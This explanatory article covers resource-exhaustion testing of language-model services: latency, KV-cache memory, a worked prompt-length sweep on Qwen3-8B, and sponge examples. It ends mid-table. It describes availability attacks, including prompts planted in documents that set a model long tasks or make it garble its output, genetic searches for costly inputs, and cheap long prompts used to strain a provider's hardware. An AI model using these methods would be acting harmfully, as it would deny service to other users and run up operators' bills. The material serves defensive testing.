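# Resource-exhaustion evaluations of language models: measuring latency, peak memory and input-size scaling as a safety test

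## What resource-exhaustion tests measure, and why they count as safety tests

A resource-exhaustion evaluation measures how the time, memory and cost of running a language model grow with the input or the load, and what happens when the hardware reaches its limit. Most large language models run on GPUs (graphics processing units, chips that do many calculations in parallel), which have fixed memory and speed. Many users share a GPU, so one request can take up capacity that the others need. Testers send increasingly long prompts, prompts that trigger very long answers, or more requests at once, and record whether the service slows down predictably or fails.

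The measurements come from performance engineering, where people use them to compare products and decide how many machines to buy. They bear on safety because an attacker can deliberately drive up the same quantities, and other people may be relying on the service when that happens.

### One request, from arrival to release

The server first splits the incoming text into tokens, the units a model reads and writes, each often a word or part of one. From here on, prompt length means the number of tokens in the prompt. *Metrics*, a page in the documentation of vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, lists the events that follow. The request enters a queue, and a scheduler starts it when there is room. The model processes the prompt and produces a first output token, then further tokens one by one, until it emits an end marker or reaches a length limit. The server can then reuse the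 request's memory for other requests.

Prefill is the stage in which the model processes the whole prompt before producing its first output token. It involves two kinds of work that grow at different rates. The first is passing each token through the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. This takes roughly two operations per weight for each token, by the estimate in *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026), so doubling the prompt doubles this work. The second is attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on the tokens before it. Attention compares tokens in pairs. A prompt of 1,000 tokens contains about half a million pairs and a prompt of 2,000 tokens about two million, so doubling the prompt quadruples the comparisons. On short prompts, the first kind makes up most of the work, and the total grows almost in proportion to prompt length. On very long prompts, attention makes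 up most of it. *SnapStream* (2025) describes attention as dominating prefill time, which fits the long sequences it studies but not a typical chat message.

Prefill also adds to the KV cache, where the server stores each token's keys and values so that it doesn't have to recompute them when later tokens need them for attention. Every token adds an entry of the same size, so the cache grows in proportion to the total number of tokens in the prompt and answer, while the attention work grows faster than that. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (Anwar and Keshvadi, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, needs 128 KiB per token, or 512 MiB for a prompt of 4,096 tokens. On an Nvidia L4, a GPU with 24 GB of memory, the weights take up about 16 GB, leaving room for at most 15 such prompts. The memory needed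 per token depends on the model's architecture as well as its size. Qwen2.5-7B is only slightly smaller but needs 56 KiB per token.

During decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step, the GPU reads all the weights and the request's cache from memory but does little arithmetic with them, so memory speed limits how fast decode runs. According to *Human-Less LLM Serving*, a server that aims at 100 milliseconds per token leaves its arithmetic units idle for over 90% of each step unless it runs requests together. Running them together is efficient because one read of the weights serves the whole group. If the group is fixed, new requests have to wait until its last answer is complete. Continuous batching removes that wait by letting requests join and leave the group at every decode step. *Cache Your Prompt When It's Green* (2025) explains that this makes much better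 use of the GPU.

Requests that share a server can slow each other down. If the server runs a new request's long prefill in one piece, every answer in progress pauses until the prefill ends. Many servers now split long prefills into chunks and mix them with decode steps, so all the answers slow down instead of stopping. Memory can also run short as answers grow. vLLM then returns a running request to the queue so that others can finish, and later redoes its prefill. The user sees the answer stop partway and resume after a pause, so a memory shortage also increases latency, partly because the server repeats work.

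### The quantities a tester can record

| Quantity | Definition | What drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | Delay between sending a request and receiving its first output token | The queue, then prefill |
| Time per output token | Average delay between successive output tokens once the answer has begun | Decode, and how many requests share each step |
| Total time | Delay between sending a request and receiving its last token | All stages; in long answers mostly the number of output tokens |
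| Throughput | Work completed per second across all users | Batching, and the memory free for the KV cache |
| Peak memory | Largest amount of memory in use at any moment of a run | The weights, which stay constant, plus the caches of all running requests |

*Human-Less LLM Serving* puts operators' usual targets for chat at 500 milliseconds to 2 seconds for the first token and 50 to 100 milliseconds for each token after it. *Towards Resource-Efficient Serverless LLM Inference with SLINFER* (2025) gives human reading speed as about 250 tokens a minute, or one every 240 milliseconds. A service that takes 200 milliseconds per token, twice the upper target, can therefore still produce text faster than people read it.

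A tester can misread each of these numbers. *FairBatching* (2025) splits time to first token into queueing time and prefill time, and only prefill time is due to the prompt itself. The paper also distinguishes the gap between two particular tokens from the average gap over an answer, because the average can hide a long pause. If an answer of 100 tokens arrives at 50 milliseconds per token with a single five-second pause in the middle, the average is 100 milliseconds per token, which is on target.

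Throughput has more than one definition. *Meta-Metrics and Best Practices for System-Level Inference Performance Benchmarking* (2025) defines it as the number of tokens produced divided by generation time, excluding the time to first token. This definition suits comparisons of steady output speed, but in a test of long prompts it would leave out the delay the test is meant to find, so requests completed per second is a safer measure. Peak memory is also hard to measure, because serving programs commonly reserve their share of GPU memory at start-up. Memory use measured from outside the program then stays constant regardless of the prompts. The useful measure is the fraction of the KV cache in use, which vLLM reports.

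### Availability as a security property

Security engineers want a system to keep its secrets, give results that nobody has tampered with, and be available when people need it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2 E2025, applies this division to AI. It describes an availability breakdown of a generative AI system as an attack meant to disrupt other users' "timely and consistent access to its outputs or functionality". Because access must be timely, an attacker can succeed by making a service slow enough, without taking it down. The attack must also be aimed at other users, so a person who waits a long time for an answer to their own enormous prompt has not suffered an availability attack.

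The taxonomy lists energy-latency attacks, which increase the time and energy a model needs and require only the ability to send it queries, under predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast. It has no separate entry of that name for generative AI, though its diagram of attacks on generative systems includes "increased computation" under availability. Vassilev and colleagues also describe an indirect route, in which a third party plants an instruction in a web page or document that the model will read. A short instruction can set the model a time-consuming task before it answers. In their other examples, which use hardly any resources, the attacker tells the model not to use its search function or makes it garble its output so that later steps break. A service that passes every load test can therefore still lose availability through attacks that don't exhaust its resources.

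In another respect, the NIST document is the narrower of the two. It leaves attacks on the platform that hosts a model to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies, and it excludes flaws that cause trouble without an attacker. A resource-exhaustion evaluation has to cover the hosting software as well as the model, since a long prompt strains both. The document also doesn't recommend how much risk is acceptable, so it gives testers no threshold for passing.

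*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks that make a model write too much. It classifies the resulting behaviour by whether the extra text still serves the task and whether the model is still heading towards a stop. In *overthinking*, both are true. The answer is relevant and does end, but it is far longer than needed, as when a reasoning model writes pages to add 2 and 3. In *unbounded drift*, the text no longer serves the task or the model is no longer heading towards a stop, and the model repeats itself or an agent (a model that acts through tools) keeps calling its tools. Some cases begin as overthinking and become drift, and the survey classifies these by the mechanism that mainly keeps the output going.

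The distinction helps testers because the two classes need different remedies. A cap on output length stops drift with little effect on honest users, but the same cap may cut off a long answer that somebody wanted. Both classes concern decode, so a prompt of 100,000 tokens with a one-word answer belongs to neither, even though it requires a lot of prefill computation and memory. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also note that the studies they collect are hard to compare because they use different metrics and different assumptions about the attacker.

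### Slow service, no service and a large bill

Resource exhaustion can do harm in three ways. It can delay answers, which may be a nuisance in a chat and a serious problem in a voice assistant. It can leave requests unanswered because the server crashes or hangs, or because requests arrive faster than it can process them. It can also run up a large bill, known as denial of wallet, even when every answer arrives on time. OWASP, a foundation whose lists of software risks many security teams use, covers such harms under "unbounded consumption".

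Whether an attack causes higher bills or slower service depends largely on how a company pays for computing. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which manipulated tools stretched an agent's run to more than 60,000 tokens. At the $25 per million output tokens they list for Claude Opus 4.6, such a run would cost about $1.50 if all the tokens were output, and ten thousand runs would cost about $15,000. A company that buys access by the token would pay that bill. One that runs the model on its own GPUs would pay the same for the hardware, but its users would wait longer. If that company's system automatically rents more machines under load, the attack would raise its bill instead.

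Resource exhaustion does not require an attacker. Zhang and colleagues give the January 2025 launch of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, as an example without malice, in which heavy traffic and long chains of reasoning together used up the available capacity and disrupted the service. However, the Reuters report they cite for the restrictions that followed describes limits on registration because of a cyberattack, so the cause is less clear than they suggest. Ordinary overload and an attack look much alike from the server's side, and a load test is informative about both.

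### Model, server and application

The meaning of a measurement depends on what the tester is testing. When the tester runs the model alone, one request at a time on known hardware, the most portable result is the number of tokens it generates for a given prompt. Anyone who runs the same weights with the same settings should get a similar count. The measured times apply only to similar hardware and software.

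Anwar and Keshvadi's experiment shows how much the serving software contributes to latency. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on an L4 under vLLM and under SGLang, a rival program, and recorded 63,288 requests. With prompts of 8,192 tokens and each program's default settings, the median time to first token was 64 times as long under vLLM. On this GPU, SGLang cut long prefills into chunks by default and vLLM did not. Switching that setting on in vLLM removed between 30 and 67% of the latency gap (on a logarithmic scale), depending on the condition, so SGLang's way of storing the KV cache cannot explain the whole gap. With chunking on in both programs, their throughput at one load differed by less than 5%, but their median time to first token still differed twelvefold, because the slightly slower program could not keep up with arriving requests and its queue kept growing. Both versions are now old, and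 newer releases of vLLM use chunks wherever they can. Testers still have good reason to record the version, the GPU and the settings that the program actually adopted, which Anwar and Keshvadi took from its start-up log.

An application adds its own instructions, documents, tools and limits. Its requests often begin with the same long text, and a server can store the cache for that text once. Anwar and Keshvadi calculate that if 90% of each 4,096-token prompt is shared, up to 139 requests fit on the L4 instead of 15. A tester who sends only prompts with no shared text will therefore underestimate how many requests the application can handle. Sending the same prompt repeatedly is also a mistake, because the test will then mostly measure the cache. vLLM's *Production Metrics* include a count of the tokens computed during prefill, excluding cached ones, so a tester can detect the second mistake.

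A time to first token of eight seconds can have different causes, depending on what is being tested. If the model is running alone on an idle server, prefill is slow at that prompt length on that hardware, and a limit on input length would help. On a busy server, most of the delay may be queueing, in which case the operator needs more capacity or stricter admission. In a whole application, a document search may run first, so that the model doesn't receive the prompt until the seventh second. The operator can use the server's log to separate queueing from prefill, but an outside tester of a commercial service has no such log and sees only the total delay.

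Zhang and colleagues recommend that studies report at least one figure from each of three levels: output length or latency for the model, GPU or memory use for the hardware, and throughput for the application. This would make papers easier to compare, but readers could not tell from the figures alone what was tested, because a tester can record all of them on a server with no application around it.

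## A prompt-length sweep worked through on one open model

A prompt-length sweep is a series of runs in which only the number of input tokens changes. A tester can predict most of the result from the model's published dimensions. If a measurement differs from the prediction, the tester can look for the cause in the server or the test. This example uses Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on one GPU with 48 GB of memory.

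### Checking the configuration

The model card, Hugging Face's *Qwen3 8B*, lists 8.2 billion weights. About 6.95 billion of them lie outside the embedding tables, which convert between tokens and numbers. Prefill does little arithmetic with those tables, so 6.95 billion is the figure to use. Every token passes through all 36 layers, each of which has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads that carry out attention in parallel. The card omits the width of a head, but the model's configuration file lists it as 128, so the total attention width is 32 × 128 = 4,096.

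The card also gives three context limits. The model natively handles 32,768 tokens. The configuration file sets 40,960, which leaves room for an output of 32,768 tokens and a prompt of 8,192. The developers validated the model up to 131,072 tokens with YaRN, a method that rescales the model's position encoding to handle longer texts. A server that takes its limit from the configuration file will use 40,960 unless the operator changes it. Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* recommends setting a lower limit where the model's default would cause memory problems. The tester needs to know which limit applies, because some of the most informative runs are close to it.

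### Predicting the time

At two operations per weight, passing N prompt tokens through the model's P weights takes 2PN operations. The attention work comes on top of that. In each layer, the model compares one token's query with another's key and then adds in the other token's value, weighted by the result. Each of these two steps takes about 2d operations, where d is the total attention width, so a pair costs 4d. A token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens, so there are about N²/2 pairs, and a layer needs 2dN² operations. With L layers, the total is:

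prefill operations ≈ 2PN + 2LdN²

For Qwen3-8B, P is 6.95 billion, L is 36 and d is 4,096. The attention term exceeds the weight term once N passes P/(Ld), or about 47,000 tokens.

The change is easy to see on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. A slope of 1 means the number of operations grows in proportion to prompt length, and a slope of 2 means it grows with the square of length. For this formula, the slope at N tokens is 1 + N/(N + 47,000), which is 1.02 at 1,024 tokens, 1.41 at 32,768 and 1.74 at 131,072. A prompt of 131,072 tokens is 32 times as long as one of 4,096 but takes about 111 times as many operations.

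These calculated figures leave out fixed costs and assume that the GPU performs every operation equally fast. For comparison, *FlashPrefill V2* (2026) reports the measured time to first token of Llama-3.1-8B, a model of nearly the same size, with SGLang serving one request at a time.

| Prompt tokens | Qwen3-8B, predicted operations (trillions) | Growth on previous row | Llama-3.1-8B, measured time to first token (seconds) | Growth on previous row |
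|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 62 | | 0.15 | |
| 8,192 | 134 | 2.16× | 0.29 | 1.93× |
| 16,384 | 307 | 2.30× | 0.63 | 2.17× |
| 32,768 | 772 | 2.52× | 1.49 | 2.37× |
| 65,536 | 2,178 | 2.82× | 3.95 | 2.65× |
| 131,072 | 6,888 | 3.16× | 11.81 | 2.99× |

In both columns, each doubling of prompt length adds more than the last. The measured times grow somewhat more slowly, by a factor of 79 over the whole range instead of 111. Part of the difference comes from the models, since the same formula gives a factor of about 103 for Llama, which has 32 layers. The rest probably comes from fixed overhead and lower GPU efficiency on short prompts, which both raise the first few measured times and so reduce the growth factor.

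The paper's method skips most of the attention comparisons on long prompts, which offers a rough check that attention is the cause. The first token arrives only 1.02 times as fast at 4,096 tokens, but 2.15 times as fast at 131,072. A server with this kind of sparse attention therefore needs a different prediction, with a smaller quadratic term.

### Predicting the memory

For each token, the KV cache stores one key and one value in each of the 36 layers for each of the 8 key-value heads. Each key or value contains 128 numbers, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each, so the cache takes 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes per token. Four query heads share each key-value head. Without this sharing, the cache would be four times as large, but attention would take the same amount of computation.

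A prompt of 32,768 tokens therefore needs 4.8 GB of cache, and one of 131,072 needs 19.3 GB. The model's files take up 16.4 GB, according to Hugging Face's *Qwen3-8B* file listing. If 90% of a 48 GB card is usable, that leaves 26.8 GB for the cache, enough for about 180,000 tokens. The real figure will be a little lower, because the server also needs working memory for its calculations.

A single request can't fill the cache on this card, because it reaches the highest context limit, 131,072 tokens, while more than a quarter of the cache is still free. A sweep that sends one request at a time therefore tests behavior at the context limit but not memory exhaustion. To reach the memory limit, the tester can send two of the longest prompts at once, which would need 38.7 GB, or use vLLM's option for setting the cache size in bytes to make the cache smaller.

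A larger cache also increases the time per output token, because the GPU reads the whole cache and the weights at every decode step. Each additional 1,000 tokens of prompt adds 0.15 GB to the 16.4 GB of weights, so each step should take about 0.9% longer. Zhang and Ma (2026) timed Qwen3-8B on an Nvidia GB10, a small desktop machine, for *MemArena*, a benchmark for personal assistants that remember conversations. They found 71.3 milliseconds per output token plus 0.63 milliseconds for every 1,000 prompt tokens, an increase of 0.88%. The close agreement is partly luck, but it suggests that memory traffic is the right thing to count. At 131,072 tokens, the cache would be larger than the weights, and each output token would take a little over twice as long as after a short prompt.

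Compressing the weights makes this effect stronger. *Tetra* (2026) compresses models to about 2.7 bits per weight. Its 8B model produced 144.5 tokens per second after a 5-token prompt and 110.0 after one of 8,192 tokens, a drop of 24%. On Zhang and Ma's fitted curve for the uncompressed Qwen3-8B, the drop at that length is about 7%. The difference is probably because compression shrinks the weights but not the cache, so the cache makes up more of what the GPU reads.

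### Choosing the lengths and the prompts

Prompt lengths that double from 128 to 32,768 tokens give nine points, evenly spaced on a logarithmic graph. Adding one or two lengths that are not powers of two, such as 3,000, is useful because GPU software processes tokens in blocks of fixed size, and powers of two may fit those blocks unusually well. Zhang and Ma found that Qwen3-8B's prefill time rose in steps on prompts under 1,000 tokens.

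The context limit covers input and output together, so with a limit of 40,960 tokens and an output of 64, the longest acceptable prompt is 40,896. The tester can add three prompts around that length, at 40,832, 40,896 and 40,960 tokens. The server should refuse the last of these or shorten its output, and a later section covers how to classify its response. A second series, with YaRN on and the limit at 131,072, adds prompts of 65,536, 130,944, 131,008 and 131,072 tokens. It should also repeat 4,096 and 32,768 to check that the new configuration hasn't changed the timing. According to the model card, open-source servers apply YaRN's scaling to texts of every length, which can make the model worse on short ones. An operator who doesn't need long prompts therefore has good reason to leave YaRN off, in which case only the first series describes the deployment.

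The tester should count tokens rather than characters, since texts with the same number of characters can contain very different numbers of tokens. The tester also has to use the server's count. AIPerf, NVIDIA's benchmarking tool for language-model services, counts prompt tokens itself by default, and NVIDIA's *AIPerf Metrics Reference* notes that this count leaves out special tokens and may differ from the server's. A few extra tokens make no difference to a prompt of 8,192, but they can push a run meant to be just below the limit over it.

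Every run should produce the same number of output tokens, because otherwise a difference in total time could come from the answers instead of the prompts. The tester can set vLLM and similar servers to ignore the end marker or to enforce a minimum length. Zhang and Ma generated exactly 64 tokens each time. One token would be enough to measure the time to first token, but 64 also give a fair estimate of the time per output token. Qwen3's thinking mode, which is on by default, makes the model write out its reasoning before it answers, but with a fixed output length this doesn't change the number of tokens generated.

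Each prompt needs to be unique from its first token, because prefix caching lets the server reuse the KV cache of any earlier prompt that begins the same way. A random string at the end doesn't help, since everything before it still matches. Zhang and Ma put a unique string at the start of each prompt and switched the prefix cache off, so the test would still have been valid if either measure had failed.

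According to NVIDIA's *Command Line Options*, AIPerf by default uses the same random seed in each round of a test, so that every round has an identical workload. This makes rounds easier to compare, but with prefix caching on, the server could answer every round after the first partly from its cache. The tester can switch the cache off or choose the option that changes the seed each time. NVIDIA cautions that varying the inputs mixes their effect with ordinary variation in speed, but this matters little in a sweep where all prompts of a given length have the same number of tokens, because the prefill time of a model like Qwen3-8B depends on the number of tokens and hardly at all on their content.

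An operator may still want to know how fast the service is with the cache on, as it would be in production. Long prompts still add delay in that case. *Taking Tokenization off the Host for Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) tested prompts of 32,000 tokens or more, with at least 99.85% of the tokens already in the cache. So little prefill remained that the time the server's CPU spent splitting the text into tokens became a noticeable part of the delay. That work grows with the length of the text, whether or not the text is cached.

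### Running the sweep

The first requests after a server starts are usually slow for reasons unrelated to their length. NVIDIA's *Warmup Phase Configuration* lists several, including compiling code for the GPU, allocating memory and opening network connections. Zhang and Ma discarded four warm-up requests and report that the first request after start-up took several seconds. AIPerf runs a warm-up phase only if the tester configures one. One of the warm-up prompts should be as long as the longest in the sweep, because some software compiles code or allocates memory only when it first receives a prompt of that size.

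After that, the tester should send the prompts in random order of length. If they run from shortest to longest, anything that changes slowly during the test, such as the temperature of the GPU, will look like an effect of length. AIPerf by default goes through the whole list of lengths once per round. This spreads slow changes across all the lengths, but each length still follows the same one every time, so a prompt that leaves the server in a bad state will always slow down prompts of the same length. Zhang and Ma randomised the order of all 70 of their timed requests, five at each of 14 lengths.

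The number of repetitions needed depends on which figure the tester wants to report. Five are enough for a rough median but not for a 95th percentile, the time that only one request in 20 exceeds. Even with 20 runs, there is a 36% chance that none is slower than the true 95th percentile. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 59 runs at each length, or 299 for the 99th percentile. AIPerf allows at most ten rounds, so 60 runs would mean six requests per length in each round. The tester should then calculate the percentile from all 60 together. The slowest of six requests falls, on average, only at about the 86th percentile, so averaging ten separate "95th percentiles" would make the service look faster than it is.

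A tester can estimate beforehand how long the sweep will take. Zhang and Ma's results imply that their machine performed about 68 trillion operations per second on the weights. *HARISSA* (2026) measured 28 milliseconds per output token for an 8B model under vLLM on an Nvidia A40, a 48 GB card. If the card in this example performs 70 trillion operations per second and decodes at the same speed as the A40, 60 repetitions of the first series take a little over an hour. The second series takes more than four hours, nearly all of it on the prompts close to 131,072 tokens, which need about 98 seconds each. A tester with less time could report percentiles for the shorter lengths and only a median for the longest.

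AIPerf's default time limit for a request is six hours, which is too long for this test because one hung request could use up the whole session. A five-minute limit would allow about three times the predicted maximum. The tester should record any request that reaches the limit and keep it in the results, because the test is meant to find such requests.

The sweep begins and ends with short prompts. The tester sends a batch of 1,024-token prompts before the longest runs and another batch after them, then compares their latency. If the second batch is slower, the server has not recovered. The tester can also send a short prompt immediately after each one above the limit, because a server may correctly reject an oversized request but fail to release resources it had reserved for it.

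### Why a fit to short prompts misleads

*Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) found that time to first token rose roughly in a straight line with prompt length, in tests that included prompts of 8,192 tokens. The R² was at least 0.986, where 1 is a perfect fit, so a straight line describes prompts in this range well. Extending the line to 131,072 tokens would avoid slow, expensive tests of long prompts, but it would be a bad basis for a forecast.

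Extrapolating from short prompts can badly underestimate the computation needed for long ones, as the formula for Qwen3-8B illustrates. A straight line fitted to its predictions for 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens has an R² of 0.999. Extended to 131,072 tokens, the line gives less than a third of the operations that the formula does, or 31 seconds instead of 98 at 70 trillion operations per second. A power law fitted to the same four points has an exponent of 1.07, and its forecast is still too low by a factor of 2.7. The straight line fits the short prompts well because attention accounts for only 15% of the work at 8,192 tokens, and a slightly steeper slope can approximate that contribution.

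Fixed overhead can push the error further in the same direction. Zhang and Ma fitted a curve with constant, linear and quadratic terms. For Qwen3-8B, the result was 127 milliseconds, plus 205.6 milliseconds per 1,000 tokens, plus 2.73 milliseconds times the square of the length in thousands of tokens. At 1,000 tokens, the constant makes up more than a third of the total, and the slope on a logarithmic graph is only 0.63. A tester who measured only around that length might conclude that the service becomes more efficient as prompts get longer. At 12,600 tokens, the longest prompt that Zhang and Ma tested, the slope is still only about 1.1.

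Zhang and Ma's curve has the right shape but is uncertain far beyond their data. Its linear and quadratic terms become equal at about 75,000 tokens, while the operation count puts the crossover at 47,000. The quadratic term contributes only about 14% of the time at the longest prompt they measured, so small errors in the data can change the estimate of that term a good deal. At 131,072 tokens, the curve gives 74 seconds, while the operation count at that machine's speed gives roughly 100. Zhang and Ma use the curve only for prompts within the range they measured, where its typical error is 2.6%.

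The best remedy is to measure on both sides of the crossover, which is possible on a 48 GB card because it can hold a prompt of 131,008 tokens. The tester can also fit the curve to the runs of up to 32,768 tokens, predict the longest run from it, and publish the error. If a run that long isn't possible, the tester should report the slope between the two longest lengths measured and make no claim about longer ones.

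A fitted curve also applies only to the set-up it was measured on. *Tetra* measured a 4B model on an Nvidia L40S, another 48 GB card, with two versions of its prefill code. With a prompt of 8,192 tokens, the first output token took 37.2 seconds with one version and 6.7 seconds with the other. Adding hardware can change the curve's shape as well as its height. In the Grace Blackwell tests, splitting each calculation between two machines cut the time for 8,192-token prompts to between 60 and 82% of the single-machine time. For Llama-3.1-8B, it also added 24 to 47 milliseconds to 128-token prompts, because the machines had to exchange results. The same model therefore has a flatter curve on two machines.

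### Measuring memory

vLLM reserves its memory at start-up, so the memory use shown by nvidia-smi, Nvidia's monitoring program, stays flat during a sweep. The default share is 92% of the card's memory in vLLM's current documentation and 90% in Red Hat's version. According to an answer in the vLLM forum thread *What is Included in -gpu-memory-utilization*, this share covers the weights, the KV cache, working memory and overhead. On a 48 GB card, nvidia-smi will show at least 43 GB in use before the first request arrives, and about the same after a prompt of 131,008 tokens.

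vLLM's own metric for the share of the KV cache in use does change with the prompt. Another thread on the forum, *Interpret process_memory metrics available from /metrics endpoint*, explains that 100% means a full cache. By the arithmetic above, a prompt of 32,768 tokens should bring it to about 18%, and the longest prompt to about 72%. It should fall back when the request ends, unless the server keeps the cache for later reuse. AIPerf collects the server's metrics automatically, but a request that starts and finishes between two readings leaves no trace, so short prompts may appear to use no cache at all.

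This metric follows the number of tokens closely because vLLM stores the cache using PagedAttention. This method divides the reserved memory into blocks of 16 tokens by default and assigns them to a request as the request needs them, even if they aren't next to each other. Earlier servers commonly set aside one continuous stretch of memory for the longest text a request might produce, so a short request could take up as much space as a long one. With PagedAttention, a request to Qwen3-8B wastes less than one block, or 2.4 MB.

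The tester can watch memory grow directly by running the model without a serving program in PyTorch, the software library underneath most of these systems. PyTorch counts both allocated memory, which the model's data currently occupies, and reserved memory, which is everything PyTorch has obtained from the GPU, as Intel's *Memory Management* explains. When the program no longer needs some memory, PyTorch keeps it for reuse instead of returning it. According to TU Berlin's *Memory Management on GPU*, this is why nvidia-smi shows more memory in use than the program has allocated.

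The difference is particularly important in the recovery check. Reserved memory will stay high after a very long prompt even if everything is working. If allocated memory also stays high, the program may be failing to free it, and repeating the long prompt will show whether the amount keeps growing. Peak allocated memory is the figure to plot against prompt length. *FBS* (2026), which tests a faster way of processing text, records this peak across both prefill and decode. The tester has to reset the peak before each run, or the reading for every short prompt that follows a long one will be the long prompt's peak.

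*FBS* also waits for the GPU to finish before it reads the clock. A program hands work to the GPU and carries on without waiting, so a timer in the program may stop while the GPU is still calculating. Stopping the timer early makes long prompts look almost as fast as short ones. This error affects tests that run the model directly, but not tests that time responses from a server, because no token can arrive before the GPU has produced it.

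When the GPU has no room for a new allocation, PyTorch releases its unused cached memory and tries again. Its documentation describes one counter for these retries and another for out-of-memory errors. Retries take time, so a run can slow down near the memory limit without any error message. A tester who logs both counters can tell this slowdown from the one caused by attention.

Memory and time also grow at different rates, which can mislead a tester who measures only one of them. The simplest way to calculate attention stores a score for every pair of tokens. For Qwen3-8B, with 32 query heads and two bytes per score, a prompt of 16,384 tokens would need 17 GB for the scores of a single layer, and one of 32,768 would need 69 GB, more than the card holds. FlashAttention, the method that most serving programs now use or build on, avoids storing all the scores. It calculates them in small tiles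 inside the GPU's fast on-chip memory, keeps a running total and discards each tile after use. Memory use then grows only in proportion to prompt length, but the GPU still has to calculate every score, so time can rise much more steeply than memory. If peak memory does grow with the square of the length, the program has probably fallen back on the simple method, and on this card it will run out of memory between 16,384 and 32,768 tokens.

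### Testing through a closed API

Many companies offer their models only through an API, an interface that accepts requests over the internet. The tester can't see the GPU, the KV cache or other users' requests, and usually doesn't know how many weights the model has, so they can't measure peak memory or use the formulas above. They can record only the time to first token, the total time, the provider's reported token counts, the error messages and the bill.

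The time to first token now includes network time as well as any queueing and prefill. A prompt of 131,072 tokens is about half a megabyte of English, which takes 0.4 seconds to upload at 10 megabits per second, and this delay grows with prompt length, as prefill time does. AIPerf can record sending and waiting times separately, so the tester can subtract the sending time.

Queueing is harder to remove. One approach is to alternate long prompts with very short ones throughout the day. The time the short prompts take is an estimate of network and queueing delay at that hour, and the extra time the long prompts take is mostly prefill. Because a queue can only add time, the fastest few runs at each length are a better guide to prefill than the average, though the average is still worth reporting because it reflects what users experience. The estimate will be approximate because the provider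 may send long prompts to different machines or change its software during the test.

Prompt caching is easier to detect. OpenAI and Anthropic both report how many prompt tokens came from a cache, under different field names. In a sweep with unique prompts, this number should be zero or close to it, and the tester can exclude any run where it is higher. NVIDIA says that vLLM and SGLang omit this count from their responses unless the operator turns it on, so a missing value on those servers doesn't show that the cache was off.

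Output length is also harder to control on closed APIs, which generally let the tester set a maximum but not ignore the end marker. The prompt therefore has to ask for an answer that is sure to exceed the maximum, and the tester has to check the reported token count afterwards. Models that reason before they answer complicate the measurement further. AIPerf distinguishes the first token of any kind from the first token of the actual answer, but if a provider hides the reasoning, the first text may arrive only after hundreds of decode steps, and the tester could mistake this decoding for a slow prefill. Turning reasoning off, where the provider allows it, avoids the problem.

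The price of a request can be a poor guide to the computation it requires. At a flat price per token, a prompt of 131,072 tokens costs 32 times as much as one of 4,096. On a model with the same dimensions as Qwen3-8B, it would take 111 times as much computation, or about 3.5 times as much per dollar. Someone trying to strain the provider's hardware could therefore force more computation for the same money by sending long prompts, and a tester who looked only at the price of each request would miss this.

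## Sponge examples: inputs of equal length with unequal cost

The sweep in the previous section counts prompts in tokens and fixes the output length, so it can't show how much energy and time vary between requests that look the same size to a user. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) searched for inputs of a given size that took the most energy or time to process, measuring size in characters for text and pixels for images. They called these inputs sponge examples because they soak up energy. They describe a vulnerability called the energy-latency gap, which is the difference in energy and time between inputs of equal size. Their models were small translation and classification networks that few people would deploy today, but some of the causes they found also affect current language models.

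### Why inputs of the same size differ in cost

A tokenizer is a program that splits text into tokens using a fixed list of common words and word fragments. Familiar text becomes a few long tokens, while unfamiliar text becomes many short ones. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of "Athazagoraphobia", which has 16 characters and becomes four tokens: ath, az, agor and aphobia. The misspelling "Athazagoraphpbia" is the same length but becomes seven tokens: ath, az, agor, aph, p, bi and a. A 16-character string that alternates letters and slashes becomes 16 tokens. Other tokenizers would give different counts.

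The difference matters more in long prompts. Suppose a service runs Qwen3-8B and accepts up to 40,000 characters. A prompt of that length contains 10,000 tokens if the text averages four characters per token, and 40,000 if it averages one. By the formula in the previous section, prefill takes about 168 trillion operations in the first case and 1,028 trillion in the second, or 6.1 times as many. The KV cache grows from 1.5 to 5.9 GB. Limiting prompts by tokens instead of characters would remove this gap.

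Output length can differ even more. A short input that leads a translation or chat model to keep generating text can use as much computation as the output limit allows.

Neither cause applies to most image classifiers, which resize every picture to the same dimensions and return a single label. Their energy use can still vary, because many of them use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and some specialised chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which 44% of operations involved a zero on average, and a chip that skipped them used half the energy. An image that produces fewer zeros reduces that saving.

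Müller and Quiring (2024) explain in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* that images with flat areas of uniform colour do this. These areas produce values clustered tightly around zero. The network then rescales and shifts the values, which often moves the whole cluster above zero, where ReLU leaves it unchanged.

### How the search worked

Shumailov and colleagues considered three kinds of attacker. The first knows the model's architecture and weights. The second knows neither, but can send unlimited queries and measure the time or energy each one takes. The third, a blind attacker, can only reuse sponge examples found on a different model. In every case the target processes inputs on a single chip with no rate limit, and the experiments ran one input at a time. The results therefore describe the time and energy a single request uses, not its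 effect on other users.

The main method was a genetic algorithm. It starts with a pool of random inputs, measures the resources each one uses, keeps the tenth that use the most, and combines them with random changes to make the next pool. When the team had access to the model's weights, it estimated resource use by counting operations. Otherwise, it measured time or energy. For images, the team also used a gradient search, which calculates how to change every pixel to increase the network's internal values. This method doesn't work directly on text because characters can't be changed by small amounts.

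The language tests used RoBERTa, a model that classifies text, and several translation models. The image tests used seven standard classifiers. The team measured resource use on an Intel server CPU, an Nvidia GeForce 1080 Ti and a simulated chip that skips multiplications by zero.

### Results on language and images

The table gives GPU results for attackers who knew the weights, as multiples of the cost of ordinary text of the same size.

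| Task | Input size | Random text, energy | Sponge example, energy | Sponge example, time |
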